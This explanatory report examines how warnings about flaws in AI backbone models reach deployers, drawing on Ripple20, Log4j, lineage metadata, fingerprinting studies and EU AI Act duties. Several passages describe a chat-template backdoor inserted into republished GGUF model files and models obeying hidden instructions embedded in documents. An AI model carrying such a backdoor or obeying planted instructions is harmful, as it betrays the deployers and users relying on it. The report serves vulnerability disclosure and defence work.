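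Intermediaries hide their customers from the model's developer. If the maker of the assistant buys access through a cloud company, that company has the maker's contract and contact details, and the developer doesn't. If the maker buys a document-analysis service from a start-up that calls the model, the developer sees only the start-up's account, and the maker may not know which model the service uses.

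Developers of open-weight models know even less about who uses their models. Some ask users to give a name and accept a licence before downloading the files, but many let anyone take them. Even an exact download count is a poor measure of deployment, because an automated test may download the same model fifty times for a product that never goes on sale, and a hospital may run a model for years after downloading it once.

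Many deployers do not get their copy from the developer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically publish weights at full numerical precision, which need a lot of memory. Other people compress the weights and republish them in formats that are easier to run. The most common format for compressed models on Hugging Face is GGUF, which packs the weights and their settings into one file. In April 2026 the site hosted more than 1.8 million such files in about 180,000 collections. A deployer that downloads one of these files has no dealings with the original developer.

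The developer doesn't always need to identify a deployer in order to warn it, however. It can ask the cloud company to notify its customers, and the start-up can forward the message to the maker of the assistant. The third premise therefore goes too far if it means that nobody can reach a deployer whom the developer cannot name. Notice can pass along the chain as long as each intermediary cooperates. If every intermediary independently forwards a warning with probability *p*, a deployer behind *k* of them receives it with probability

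*pᵏ*

If each intermediary independently has an 80 per cent chance of forwarding a warning, the chance that it gets through falls to 64 per cent with two intermediaries and 51 per cent with three. Real firms will differ, and a contract that obliged them to forward warnings could raise these figures, but a long chain needs every firm to be very reliable. When a volunteer compresses a model file and a stranger downloads it, no such chain exists, and the hosting site may be the only organisation that can contact both.

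### When the recipient declines

A hosting site may not see handling reports of flaws as its job. Fogel and colleagues published a disclosure record that shows how two organisations between developers and deployers responded to a report. The researchers had found that someone who republishes an open model can tamper with its chat template, the part of the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The weights stay the same, so the developer's original model is not at fault. As a test, the researchers uploaded a tampered file to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning about it, and then removed the file.

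The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. The company acknowledged the report on 11 June and asked for more information, which they sent the same day. On 13 June it concluded that the behaviour concerned how the site displays chat templates and was not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions. On 20 June the researchers wrote to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer. LM Studio replied that day that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

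Taken separately, each response was defensible. The site had stored and displayed a file as it was meant to, and LM Studio had run a file that its user had chosen. Checking templates automatically is also difficult, because many organisations alter them for legitimate reasons, such as adding their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues admit that simply comparing templates with the developer's original would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

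But nobody took charge of the problem. The original developer had not made the altered copy, the site did not consider the problem its own vulnerability, and LM Studio left the matter to users, who might never have heard of it. There is no record that anyone notified deployers before publication. Fogel and colleagues offer a tool that compares the template in a downloaded file with the original, but deployers won't think to run it unless they know about the risk.

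An earlier flaw involving chat templates was much simpler to resolve because it was in a particular program, so it was clear who should fix it. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, could execute malicious code placed in a template. The flaw received a CVE number, and the library's maintainers fixed it in a new version. By contrast, the tampering that Fogel and colleagues reported works even when every program runs as designed.

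Two companies' answers to one report can't show how intermediaries usually behave. The report also concerned a weakness in the companies' own products, and they might have resisted less if asked to forward somebody else's warning. Still, the case shows a limit of any delivery system. Hugging Face employs one of FLARE-AI's lead designers and takes part in the project, so a future report of this kind might reach it within seconds, but faster delivery would not change its view of what counts as a vulnerability.

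### Signing up for a model by name

Deployers could instead subscribe to warnings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes such a system, drawing on the proposal of March 2025. A coordination center would tag each flaw report with the affected model or the type of harm, then forward it to everyone subscribed to those tags. In the paper's examples, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3" and government agencies subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

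Meta developed Llama 3.3, so the first example again concerns getting a report to the developer. But a company that had built a product on Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same tag. It could then receive a warning without telling Meta what it had built, no matter how many cloud companies or volunteers had handled the model before the company got it. It would also not have to read every advisory about every model to find the few that apply to its product.

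The main weakness of tagged subscriptions is that they reach only those who enrol, and a voluntary registry would share it. The companies most likely to enrol are probably those that already follow security advisories. Suppose 1,000 companies use a backbone and 300 subscribe, but 200 of the 300 would have seen the public advisory anyway. Only 100 more companies then receive a warning because of the subscriptions, and most of the other 700 may remain unaware.

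The tags also have to match how flaws spread, so they may need to cover image encoders and fine-tuned models as well as the best-known ancestor model. A deployer that changes its backbone model has to remember to update its subscription.

If anyone can subscribe to early warnings, an attacker can sign up for the "Llama 3.3" tag as easily as a hospital can. The center would then have to wait until a flaw was public before notifying subscribers, or check who they were and what they ran before sending them anything secret. Checking subscribers would not help the maker of the legal-research assistant if it bought its document analysis from a start-up that would not name its model, because the maker would not know which tag to choose.

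## What happened when the users of a software component could not be found

The maker of the legal-research assistant could miss a warning because it does not know which model its supplier uses. Companies have had the same trouble with ordinary software. In 2020 a security firm spent months trying to warn the makers of devices that contained a faulty library before publishing the flaws. In 2021 a flaw in another library became public about two weeks after it was first reported. Almost everyone heard that warning, but many organisations could not tell whether it applied to them.

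### Ripple20 and the missing client list

Treck is a small company that sells code for TCP/IP, the rules devices use to exchange data over a network. Over two decades, this code ended up in printers, infusion pumps and industrial controllers. In September 2019, the security firm JSOF began studying it part-time and found flaws, some of which let an attacker take over a device remotely. Someone else anonymously reported two more during the disclosure, bringing the total to 19, which JSOF called Ripple20. The table follows JSOF's *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain*, except for the date of Digi's notice, which comes from Dark Reading's *'Ripple20' Bugs Plague Enterprise, Industrial & Medical IoT Devices*.

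| When | Who learned of the flaws | How |
|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2019–20 | Treck | JSOF tracked down an email contact but at first got little response while Treck consulted its lawyers |
| February 2020 | Digi, a maker of parts for connected devices | JSOF told it directly |
| From the end of March | Treck's affected clients | Treck had a patch ready and undertook to notify them |
| During the embargo | CERT/CC, CISA and other national response teams | JSOF needed help to reach makers it could not identify or contact |
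| Late in the embargo | The security firms CyberMDX and Forescout | JSOF showed them how to recognise Treck's code on their clients' networks |
| 16 June 2020 | The public | JSOF and the coordinators published |

The embargo was supposed to last 90 days, but some vendors asked for more time, partly because of Covid-19, and it lasted more than 120.

Treck could not give JSOF a list of its direct clients because of non-disclosure agreements and other complications, so it warned them itself. But the agreements prevented anyone else from checking whether Treck had missed a client, or from asking the clients for the names of their own customers. The warnings also helped Treck's business, because some clients renewed their support contracts after learning about the flaws.

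Many devices had no obvious connection to Treck. Its clients received the source code, which they could rewrite, build into a larger library or sell under another name. In some products it was called Quadnet, Kwiknet or GHnet. When one company bought another, the record of where the code came from could be lost in an archive. JSOF's chief executive told CyberScoop that mergers and acquisitions had spread the flaws from vendor to vendor, and that some vendors had since closed.

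The code also had a second branch. In the 1990s Treck had worked with a Japanese company, now called Zuken Elmic, which later sold its own version in Asia as Kasago. JSOF wrote to the company, at one point in Japanese, but the company soon stopped replying. CERT/CC eventually reached it with the help of JPCERT/CC, its Japanese counterpart. Zuken Elmic confirmed that Kasago had some of the same flaws, and JSOF realised that Kasago was the start of another supply chain.

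### How the finders drew their own map

JSOF built its own list of Treck's users from public information and tips from partners. It also worked out network signatures, which identify Treck's code by small peculiarities in how it handles messages. CyberMDX, which protects medical devices, and Forescout, which tracks devices on companies' networks, searched their clients' networks for these signatures and found more affected products. Meanwhile, the national response teams mass-mailed long lists of companies, in effect asking whether they used the code.

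These methods weaken the third premise a little, because with enough work it may be possible to find a maker whom neither the finder nor the developer can name at first. JSOF thought the searches with other security firms were effective even though they began late. But the work took months, needed several organisations and was still unfinished at publication. According to Dark Reading, one of the coordinators expected it to take two years to find all the affected devices.

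By its last revision in September 2022, CERT/CC's public notice of the flaws, *Treck IP stacks contain multiple vulnerabilities*, listed 24 companies or divisions as affected, including Treck and Zuken Elmic themselves, and 22 as not affected. The status of at least 38 more was unknown. Many of these may never have used Treck's code, since a mass mailing reaches plenty of companies that have nothing to do with the flaws. JSOF also links to advisories from four companies missing from CERT/CC's list: ABB, Miele, Opto22 and Smiths Medical. The number of confirmed makers was therefore somewhere in the twenties, well below Forescout's estimate that the flaws could affect more than 50 vendors.

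Some answers came long after the flaws were published. Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric were still investigating when they wrote their statements to CERT/CC, dated August and September 2020. The German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, which had received Treck's code through Digi, published an advisory, Pepperl+Fuchs' *Multiple VDM100-Distance Ethernet-IP sensors with multiple vulnerabilities* (2021), in August 2021, about 18 months after Digi heard of the flaws. Its customers had no advisory from it for 14 months after the flaws became public, though it is unclear from the date when Pepperl+Fuchs itself found out.

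Those customers could have read the public warnings without realising they were affected. On 16 June, CISA's *Ripple20 Vulnerabilities Affecting Treck IP Stacks* (2020) encouraged users to install the latest version of Treck's software. A hospital that owned an infusion pump had probably never heard of Treck and could not have installed the update on the pump itself. It depended on the pump's maker, who might in turn depend on the maker of a part. Fixes can fail to reach devices through such a chain. Treck had removed one of the most serious flaws in 2009 during routine work on the code, yet devices with the old version were still in use eleven years later.

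Finding a maker also did not establish whether its products were at risk. Ricoh reported only one of the 19 flaws in its products, and Fujitsu reported three. Green Hills Software had changed the code so much that it considered the flaws far less severe in its own version. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (Critchley and Latonick, 2020) disputed the severity of some of the flaws and argued that the usual systems for numbering vulnerabilities, naming products and scoring severity do not work for such devices. A list of Treck's users was therefore useful mainly for identifying products to test, as is a list of models related to a backbone.

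### Log4j and the warning that everyone heard

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while writing an entry. An attacker who could get a certain line of text into the log, for instance by typing it into a form, could make the program fetch code from their own server and run it.

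The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes how the flaw in Log4j was disclosed. It was written by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache decided an embargo would be impractical because so many people used Log4j. Its developers worked on the fix in public, as they normally did, and posted a trial version on 6 December. Three days later the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, where a security company had posted a picture of a working attack. Apache released the fix on 10 December, earlier than planned. The Board suspected that the security company had found the flaw by studying the trial version but could not confirm this.

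A registry probably would not have let Apache warn users privately. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, and a secret shared with that many recipients would almost certainly have leaked. A registry limited to the largest vendors might have given them a few days' head start. For everyone else, a registry would have been useful mainly after the vulnerability was published.

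News of the flaw spread quickly. Many of the people the Board interviewed had first heard about it on social media, and within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The difficulty was finding the library. Apache had no list of Log4j's users and, like most open-source projects, had never tried to keep one. Organisations often did not know they were running it, because it sat inside a component of another component, where ordinary scans tended to miss it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 16 years of work for one person. That figure covers the whole response, including patching, so it is an upper limit on the time the department spent searching.

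On 13 December, three days after the fix, CISA opened a public list of products that contained Log4j, with advice on what to do about each one. A security researcher and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre helped start it, and many other researchers and vendors added entries. The people who dealt with the flaw thought well of the list. It did much of what a public registry would do, but its contributors put it together while attackers were already searching for the same products.

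The Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. It also described how Israel's cyber directorate combined scans with a database of system configurations and records from internet providers to work out who was exposed. Both examples support keeping records of where a component is used before anyone needs them. But the damage from lacking such records may have been smaller than people feared. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although it cautioned that many organisations did not collect or report such information.

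Log4j also shows a limit of a registry, since a vendor cannot enter a component it doesn't know its product contains. CISA's list filled up because thousands of engineers were suddenly looking for one library. Vendors would have to do similar work for a registry in advance, without the pressure of an emergency, and for every component that might one day have a flaw. This may be easier for AI products, since most probably rely on a handful of models rather than hundreds of libraries. It would still be hard for a company that buys a finished service from somebody else.

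### Have bills of materials solved the problem?

In the Ripple20 case, a hospital could not check whether its infusion pump contained Treck's code. Forescout pointed out that there was no public software bill of materials (SBOM) for connected devices, an inventory of a product's components that would have made the check possible.

Some organisations had SBOMs by the time of Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing these organisations, and none reported having used an SBOM to find the library. SBOMs described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers, which made them hard for customers to search automatically. The Board thought better standards would speed up the response to future flaws. It also recommended that CISA and other federal agencies map the software their systems depend on, both directly and through other components, which would amount to a registry for one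 very large customer.

This evidence is a poor guide to how well SBOMs work now. It dates from 2022, and the Board acknowledged not having reached some sectors, including medical devices and home networking equipment. More recently, the CVE Program began its pilot of product statuses only in April 2026, so more than four years after Log4j it was still testing a basic way to connect a flaw to the products that contain it. The pilot doesn't prove that SBOMs have failed, though, because the statuses would be useful even if every product had a perfect SBOM.

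Even perfect SBOMs would have helped the hospital more than they would have helped JSOF, which needed to search the inventories of products it had never heard of. JSOF could have done that only if somebody had collected the SBOMs in one place. They would also have had to list the components inside other components. A search for Treck would have missed an SBOM for a Pepperl+Fuchs sensor that listed only "Digi network module". It would also have missed one that listed Kasago instead of Treck.

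### Why models are harder to trace than code

The searches for Treck and Log4j partly worked because the products contained a copy of the faulty code. An engineer could look for Log4j's files on a server, and Forescout could recognise a device by how its copy of Treck's code behaved on the network. A product that calls a remote model contains none of the model's files. It sends text to an address, usually from the deployer's server, where outsiders cannot watch the traffic. If the request goes through an intermediary, even the deployer may see only the intermediary's address. An outsider would have to infer which model the product uses from its answers.

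A record of which products use which AI models can also go out of date much faster. An infusion pump that contained Treck's code in 2010 probably still contained it in 2020, but a deployer can switch its product to another company's model in an afternoon.

A deployer that runs its own copy of the weights is closer to the software cases, because there is a file to find. An exact copy is easy to recognise by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the fingerprint, much as rewriting made Treck's code hard to recognise. Remote models have one advantage over Log4j, because their hosts know which accounts call them, while Apache had no record of its users.

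The two cases also had remedies that were easy to describe. A device maker needed version 6.0.1.67 or later of Treck's code. An organisation that could not upgrade Log4j immediately could delete one file, JndiLookup.class, and then check that it was gone. Researchers kept finding flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more upgrades by the end of December, but each upgrade had a number, so CISA's list could specify which one to install. When a deployer switches to a corrected backbone, the version number shows only that the model has changed. Whether the attack still works depends on the deployer's prompts, filters and fine-tuning, so the entry for each product would need its own test result.

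## What is already recorded about which products use which backbones

The fourth premise of the argument for a registry is that existing records and duties do not identify the deployers who need a warning. Public lineage records are a good reason to doubt this. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, but anyone can look up which models on Hugging Face declare a particular backbone. However, people mostly create these records voluntarily or as a by-product of sharing models and code, so the records cover open models far better than closed products.

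### How a model's parent gets on record

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name its parent, the model it was made from, in the base-model tag. A program can follow these tags from child to parent to reconstruct a model's lineage, or from parent to child to list a backbone's declared descendants. The uploader fills in the tag by hand and can leave it empty.

The configuration file is another source. Software needs this file to rebuild a model's structure before loading the weights, and the file often records where the original weights came from. For example, the file for a model called rockchatbot names DialoGPT-small, a public model from Microsoft.

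Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) combined the two sources in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. They began with 1,048,575 models listed on Hugging Face in January 2025 and kept 317,133 language models that had a stated task and a usable configuration file. (The starting number is exactly how many rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header, so the list may have been cut short.) For 93 per cent of the language models, they found text that was supposed to identify the parent.

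Much of that text was useless. For a compressed copy of the model BLOOMZ, for example, the configuration file recorded only a temporary folder on the uploader's computer. The researchers kept only links to other models in their collection, which left 150,951 pairs of parent and child. A merged model appears once for each parent, so the researchers could trace a parent for fewer than half of the 317,133 models. Some of the rest are original backbones, which have no parent to record.

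A missing link near the top of a family tree can hide many models. If someone republishes Foundation-Sec without naming its parent, a search for descendants of Llama will miss that copy and everything built on it. The true gaps are probably larger than these figures suggest, because the researchers left out the half of the original list that had no stated task. Those models had far fewer downloads on average, and uploaders who left the task field empty may also have left the parent field empty.

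### How the child was made

Uploaders are less likely to record how they changed the parent. A coordinator would want to know this, because a compressed copy is more likely to keep a flaw than a heavily retrained model. Ajibode and colleagues looked for clues such as "4bit" or "lora" in configuration files, tags and model names, but could identify the method for only 47 per cent of the models. They report that Hugging Face's family-tree display leaves out models with no stated method, even if the uploader named the parent.

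To fill the gaps, they trained a program to predict the method from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. It was right for 83 per cent of 16,579 models that they had kept out of its training. The declared information contained 76 distinct sequences of changes, such as fine-tuning followed by compression. With the predictions added, there were 155 sequences, of which 86 were new, so seven of the original 76 must have disappeared. The number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

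The researchers already knew the parent models in the chains that produced the 86 new sequences and were missing only the labels for what happened at each step, so the sequences do not reveal 86 hidden backbones. Some of the sequences may also be wrong. If the program's errors are independent, it gets all the labels right in only 57 per cent of chains with three predicted steps, and one wrong label is enough to create a sequence that nobody ever used. Ajibode and colleagues argue that removing models with untraceable parents reduces the effect of these errors, but removing them does not correct wrong labels on the models that remain.

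They also kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting the same model several times. This is reasonable for statistics but would be dangerous in a warning system, because a merged model could inherit a flaw from any of its parents.

### Bills of materials that researchers generated

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can put a model's scattered documentation into one machine-readable list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of that list Hugging Face's public pages could fill. From 2,942,466 models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran each through an open-source generator from the security organisation OWASP, which writes an AIBOM from the model's page and scores it out of 100.

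The generator awards points for the share of fields filled in each category and deducts points if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Part of the AIBOM | Points available | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the file format requires | 20 | 100% |
| General metadata | 20 | 40% |
| The model's identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
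| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% |

Every file earned the 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number and the version of the format. Almost every file also had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful one in only 211 of the 97,940. The generator may have caused some of the apparent gaps. It left the field for intended use empty in every file, though at least some publishers had very likely described what their models were for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may have affected the results.

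The main limitation for the registry argument is that none of the measured fields records the model's parent. A model with a fully documented lineage could therefore get the same score as one whose backbone is unknown. The results are good evidence that public documentation is patchy, but they don't show how often it identifies the backbone. They also concern AIBOMs for models, which a researcher can generate from public pages, whereas nobody outside the company could generate one for a closed product.

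### Starting from the faulty model

A coordinator has to work in the opposite direction, from a model with a known flaw to its users. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) attempted this for 16,977 Hugging Face models in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. The models came from a database kept by the security firm Protect AI, whose automated scanner had flagged them by January 2026. The scanner looks mainly for dangerous files and for harmful operations built into a model's structure.

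The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and checked whether projects containing a model's name also published software packages. They used base-model tags to find fine-tuned derivatives, and they searched the code of Spaces, which are small applications hosted on Hugging Face. One of their examples is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative and had more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner had flagged its pickle file as able to run hidden commands.

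| Where they looked | All 16,977 flagged models | lxyuan/distilbert-student |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 models (22.1%), named in 21,313 places in 5,040 projects | Named in 594 places in 449 projects |
| Software packages | 68 models, linked to 185 packages from 111 projects | Five projects publish production software that contains it |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 models, with 419 derivatives | 24 derivatives |
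| Applications on Spaces | 657 models, in 1,239 applications | 82 applications |

One of the 449 projects is Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating tasks. Its connection to Hugging Face calls the model by name, and the project publishes ready-to-run software built from that code. A coordinator who repeated the search could write to Activepieces even if the model's publisher had never heard of it. But the coordinator would not learn which companies had installed Activepieces, only some of which would be using the feature that calls the model.

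Of the 24 derivatives, four had moved to the safer safetensors format and the others still used the older one. Nguyen and colleagues think the vulnerability may have spread to some of the derivatives, because several triggered warnings about what their files would load. However, a developer who fine-tunes a model normally saves the result in a new file, which need not contain a command hidden in the old one. The older format makes an attack possible, but using it doesn't show that a derivative contains a malicious command, and nobody had scanned most of the derivatives.

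### How far to trust the map

A project can name a model in its code without using it. The most mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. After the researchers excluded test files and files not written in Python, 817 of the 5,040 projects remained. Some of the other projects may use the models through another programming language, but a coordinator who wrote to all 5,040 would send many unnecessary warnings.

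Code that loaded a flagged model usually did so without protection. Nguyen and colleagues examined code that used 289 of the flagged models and found 554 places where the type of flaw reported by the scanner could matter. In 553 of them, the code lacked the relevant safeguard or had switched it off. The researchers did not run the programs, and the scanner may have flagged harmless models, so the figure measures exposure rather than successful attacks. A coordinator could still use the same method to decide which projects to contact first.

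The search also missed many users. It could not find programs that assemble the model's name from several pieces, it did not cover private code or other model-hosting sites, and it counted a derivative only if the uploader had tagged the parent model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider their totals a probable lower limit.

The flaws in this study were mainly in model files or the models' built-in operations, rather than in learned behaviour. This made the faulty models easier to identify, because a scanner can recognise a suspicious file but cannot similarly find every model that obeys instructions written in white text in a contract. But once someone has reported a flaw in a particular backbone, a coordinator can search for the backbone's name, whatever the flaw is. The same search can find public code that calls a model through an API.

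The premise that existing records do not identify deployers is too strong for open projects, since three researchers were able to connect flawed models to thousands of them without a registry. These projects do lack automatic warnings about flawed models. GitHub's Dependabot alerts a project when it depends on a software library with a known vulnerability, but Nguyen and colleagues say that equivalent tools for models either do not exist or are not yet mature. Such a tool could use information already in the project's code, so a registry would add less here than for closed products.

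### Lists kept by hand and credit in licences

A list maintained by hand can include products whose code is private, as long as their makers have publicly named the backbone. An early example is Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs, which Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2023. It links datasets, models and the applications built on them, so its structure is close to a registry's. Ajibode and colleagues object that such efforts depend on manual curation or incomplete documentation. Maintainers have to notice every new product and every change of backbone, and they cannot add a connection that a company has kept secret.

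A model's licence can require companies to disclose that their products use it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the product's documentation. Any model they make using Llama and distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". A coordinator could find some deployers by searching for these words. But the notice need not give the model's version or size, which an advisory would normally specify, and deployers do not have to tell Meta that their products exist.

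Many other licences have no such rule. In the data from Ajibode and colleagues, the most common licence pattern was Apache 2.0, which does not require a product to advertise its backbone. They found a declared licence for only 41 per cent of the models. Of the sequences of declared licences they traced from parent to child, 34.8 per cent were incompatible, for instance because someone had released a derivative for commercial use although the parent's licence forbade it. People who lose or ignore restrictions on commercial use may well do the same with a requirement to give credit, though this figure doesn't measure how often people break naming rules.

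### Recognising a backbone without being told

A company may also sell access to a model under its own brand without saying what it is built on. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a possible case among 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The test could not distinguish the answers of one company's own-brand flagship model from those of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The company may have rebranded a Qwen model, but requests may instead have gone to the wrong model, or the test may have missed a real difference. The match is a reason to ask the company, but it does not prove that the product is built on Qwen.

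The test is a form of fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristics it already has. A watermark, by contrast, is a mark someone adds deliberately, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) divides fingerprints into three kinds by the evidence they use.

| Evidence | How the test works | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compares patterns in the stored numbers | Anyone with the model file |
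| Internal representations | Compares the patterns of numbers that inputs produce inside the model | Someone who can run the model and inspect it |
| Outputs | Compares answers to chosen prompts | Anyone who can send the prompts |

Weights provide strong evidence, but only the company that runs a closed model has access to that model's weights. The survey describes a method that lines up corresponding blocks of weights from two models and measures their similarity. Its developers reported that it could still recognise related models after extensive further training, but comparing the weights of very large models can take a lot of computation.

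Tests of internal behaviour can also be accurate. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, which describe how a model's internal activity differs when it refuses a request. The researchers compared each of 76 models derived from six backbones, including compressed and merged versions, with all six, and the closest match was correct every time. With only 76 models tested, the true error rate could still be about 4 per cent, even for similar models. A harder problem is that the test always chose one of the six, while a coordinator examining an unknown model needs a test that can also report no match. The researchers found almost no similarity among eight models trained independently by different developers, which suggests that requiring a minimum similarity score could solve this problem.

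### How one-word answers identify a model

An outsider testing a closed product usually has only its answers. *One Token Is Enough* describes asking a model for a single token, a word or part of a word, many times and recording how often it gives each answer. Suppose one model, asked to name a side of a coin, says "heads" 90 per cent of the time and another says it 50 per cent of the time. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of frequencies and *M* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

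*D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]*

where the sums run over all the possible answers *x*. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. For the coin it is about 0.15. One question proves little, so the full test combines 40 sets of answers. Two samples from the same model were about ten times closer together than samples from different models.

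The researchers used this distance to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run, by setting a limit on how far its answers may differ from the known model's. When the limit is set so that the test wrongly accepts a different model as often as it wrongly rejects the right one, both error rates are 7.3 per cent. A shorter test with about a hundred questions kept the rate below 11 per cent. The researchers also used the distance to identify a model's family, by finding the closest fingerprint among the others. That fingerprint belonged to the documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance.

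A test with a 7.3 per cent error rate is useful for checking one supplier but poor for searching a whole market. Suppose a coordinator tests 10,000 products, of which 200 use the faulty backbone. The test would find about 185 of them and wrongly match about 715 others, so about one match in five would be correct. A stricter matching threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more of the 200. Products with a fine-tuned version of the backbone would probably be harder still to find, because the 7.3 per cent applies to recognising a particular model, not models related to it.

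In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for related models. They found that models leave recognisable traces in ordinary text, even after distillation or after developers adapt the same backbone with small sets of additional weights. But being able to tell two adapted versions apart does not mean being able to recognise that they share a backbone. The traces also weakened when the researchers altered the wording and other surface features of the text, as commercial products often do, for instance by imposing a house style or a fixed answer format.

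### Which gaps fingerprinting could fill

Fingerprinting looks most useful for public models with missing tags. Hugging Face already has their files, so it could compare the weights of each new upload with those of well-known backbones and suggest a parent for the uploader to confirm. This would not depend on the uploader's memory, and it might catch a renamed copy. The site would still need a way to handle merges, which gave the narrowest margins in the test with refusal vectors.

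Closed products are harder to test, because the tester must first know that they exist. Many also do not accept arbitrary questions. If the start-up's document-analysis service accepts only contracts and returns only summaries, neither a coordinator nor the maker of the legal-research assistant can ask it to name a side of a coin. An attacker faces the same obstacles but may lose almost nothing by trying an attack on the wrong product, and so can tolerate far more mistakes than a coordinator can.

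More simply, the maker of the assistant could require in its contract that the start-up disclose which model it uses and report any change of backbone. The maker would then know which advisories to follow, but a coordinator would still have no record of the connection unless one of the two companies shared it.

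## Which laws and official registers already require part of the information

The maker of the legal-research assistant has to negotiate for a contract that requires its supplier to name the model behind the service. A law could require this of every supplier, and several laws already make companies disclose something about their models, components or suppliers. Whether these laws undermine the fourth premise depends on who must disclose what, to whom and by when, and on whether a coordinator could search the disclosed information for a particular backbone.

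Under the EU's AI Act, the company that makes the assistant is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that only uses the product, such as the law firm, is a "deployer". A company that is a deployer in the sense that it runs or sells a product and can change it is therefore usually a provider under the Act.

### What a developer owes the makers of products

The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which include most of the language models that companies build on. These duties took effect in August 2025, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, requires a developer to write and keep up to date documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their AI systems. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding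 of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A confirmed tendency to obey hidden instructions is arguably a limitation, so a developer that left it out for months might be breaking the law.

The duty is a weak way to warn anyone, though. The developer has to make the documentation available, which it could do by updating a web page. Article 53 sets no deadline for adding a new flaw and doesn't require the developer to tell anyone that the page has changed. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture and training data, but not its known flaws. The Act also doesn't require the developer to record who received the documentation, though the developer would acquire a contact list if it made companies log in to read it.

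A developer that publishes its model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The exemption is reasonable for documentation, since anyone can inspect an open model. But the exempt developers are the least likely to know who uses their models, so they have the most difficulty passing on a warning.

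A product maker that believes a developer has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission, but it must first know whose model it is using. The maker of the assistant may not know this.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, strengthened two related duties for high-risk AI systems. These systems are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as safety components in certain regulated products. The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers, and the amendment adds AI models to the list of components. The agreement must specify the information, access and help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The maker and supplier could include a promise to report flaws within a week, but the law doesn't require one.

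Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this requires a company building a hiring tool on downloaded weights to have an agreement with the model's developer. Developers of open models would then learn who some of their users are. But they may argue that the licence is the agreement, in which case they would learn nothing new.

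The other strengthened duty is closer to a flaw notice. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". The duty covers whole AI systems rather than bare models, and the original provider can avoid it by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine, but neither applies yet. Both start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

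### Incident reports go to the authorities

The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the Act as first adopted. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately.

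Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

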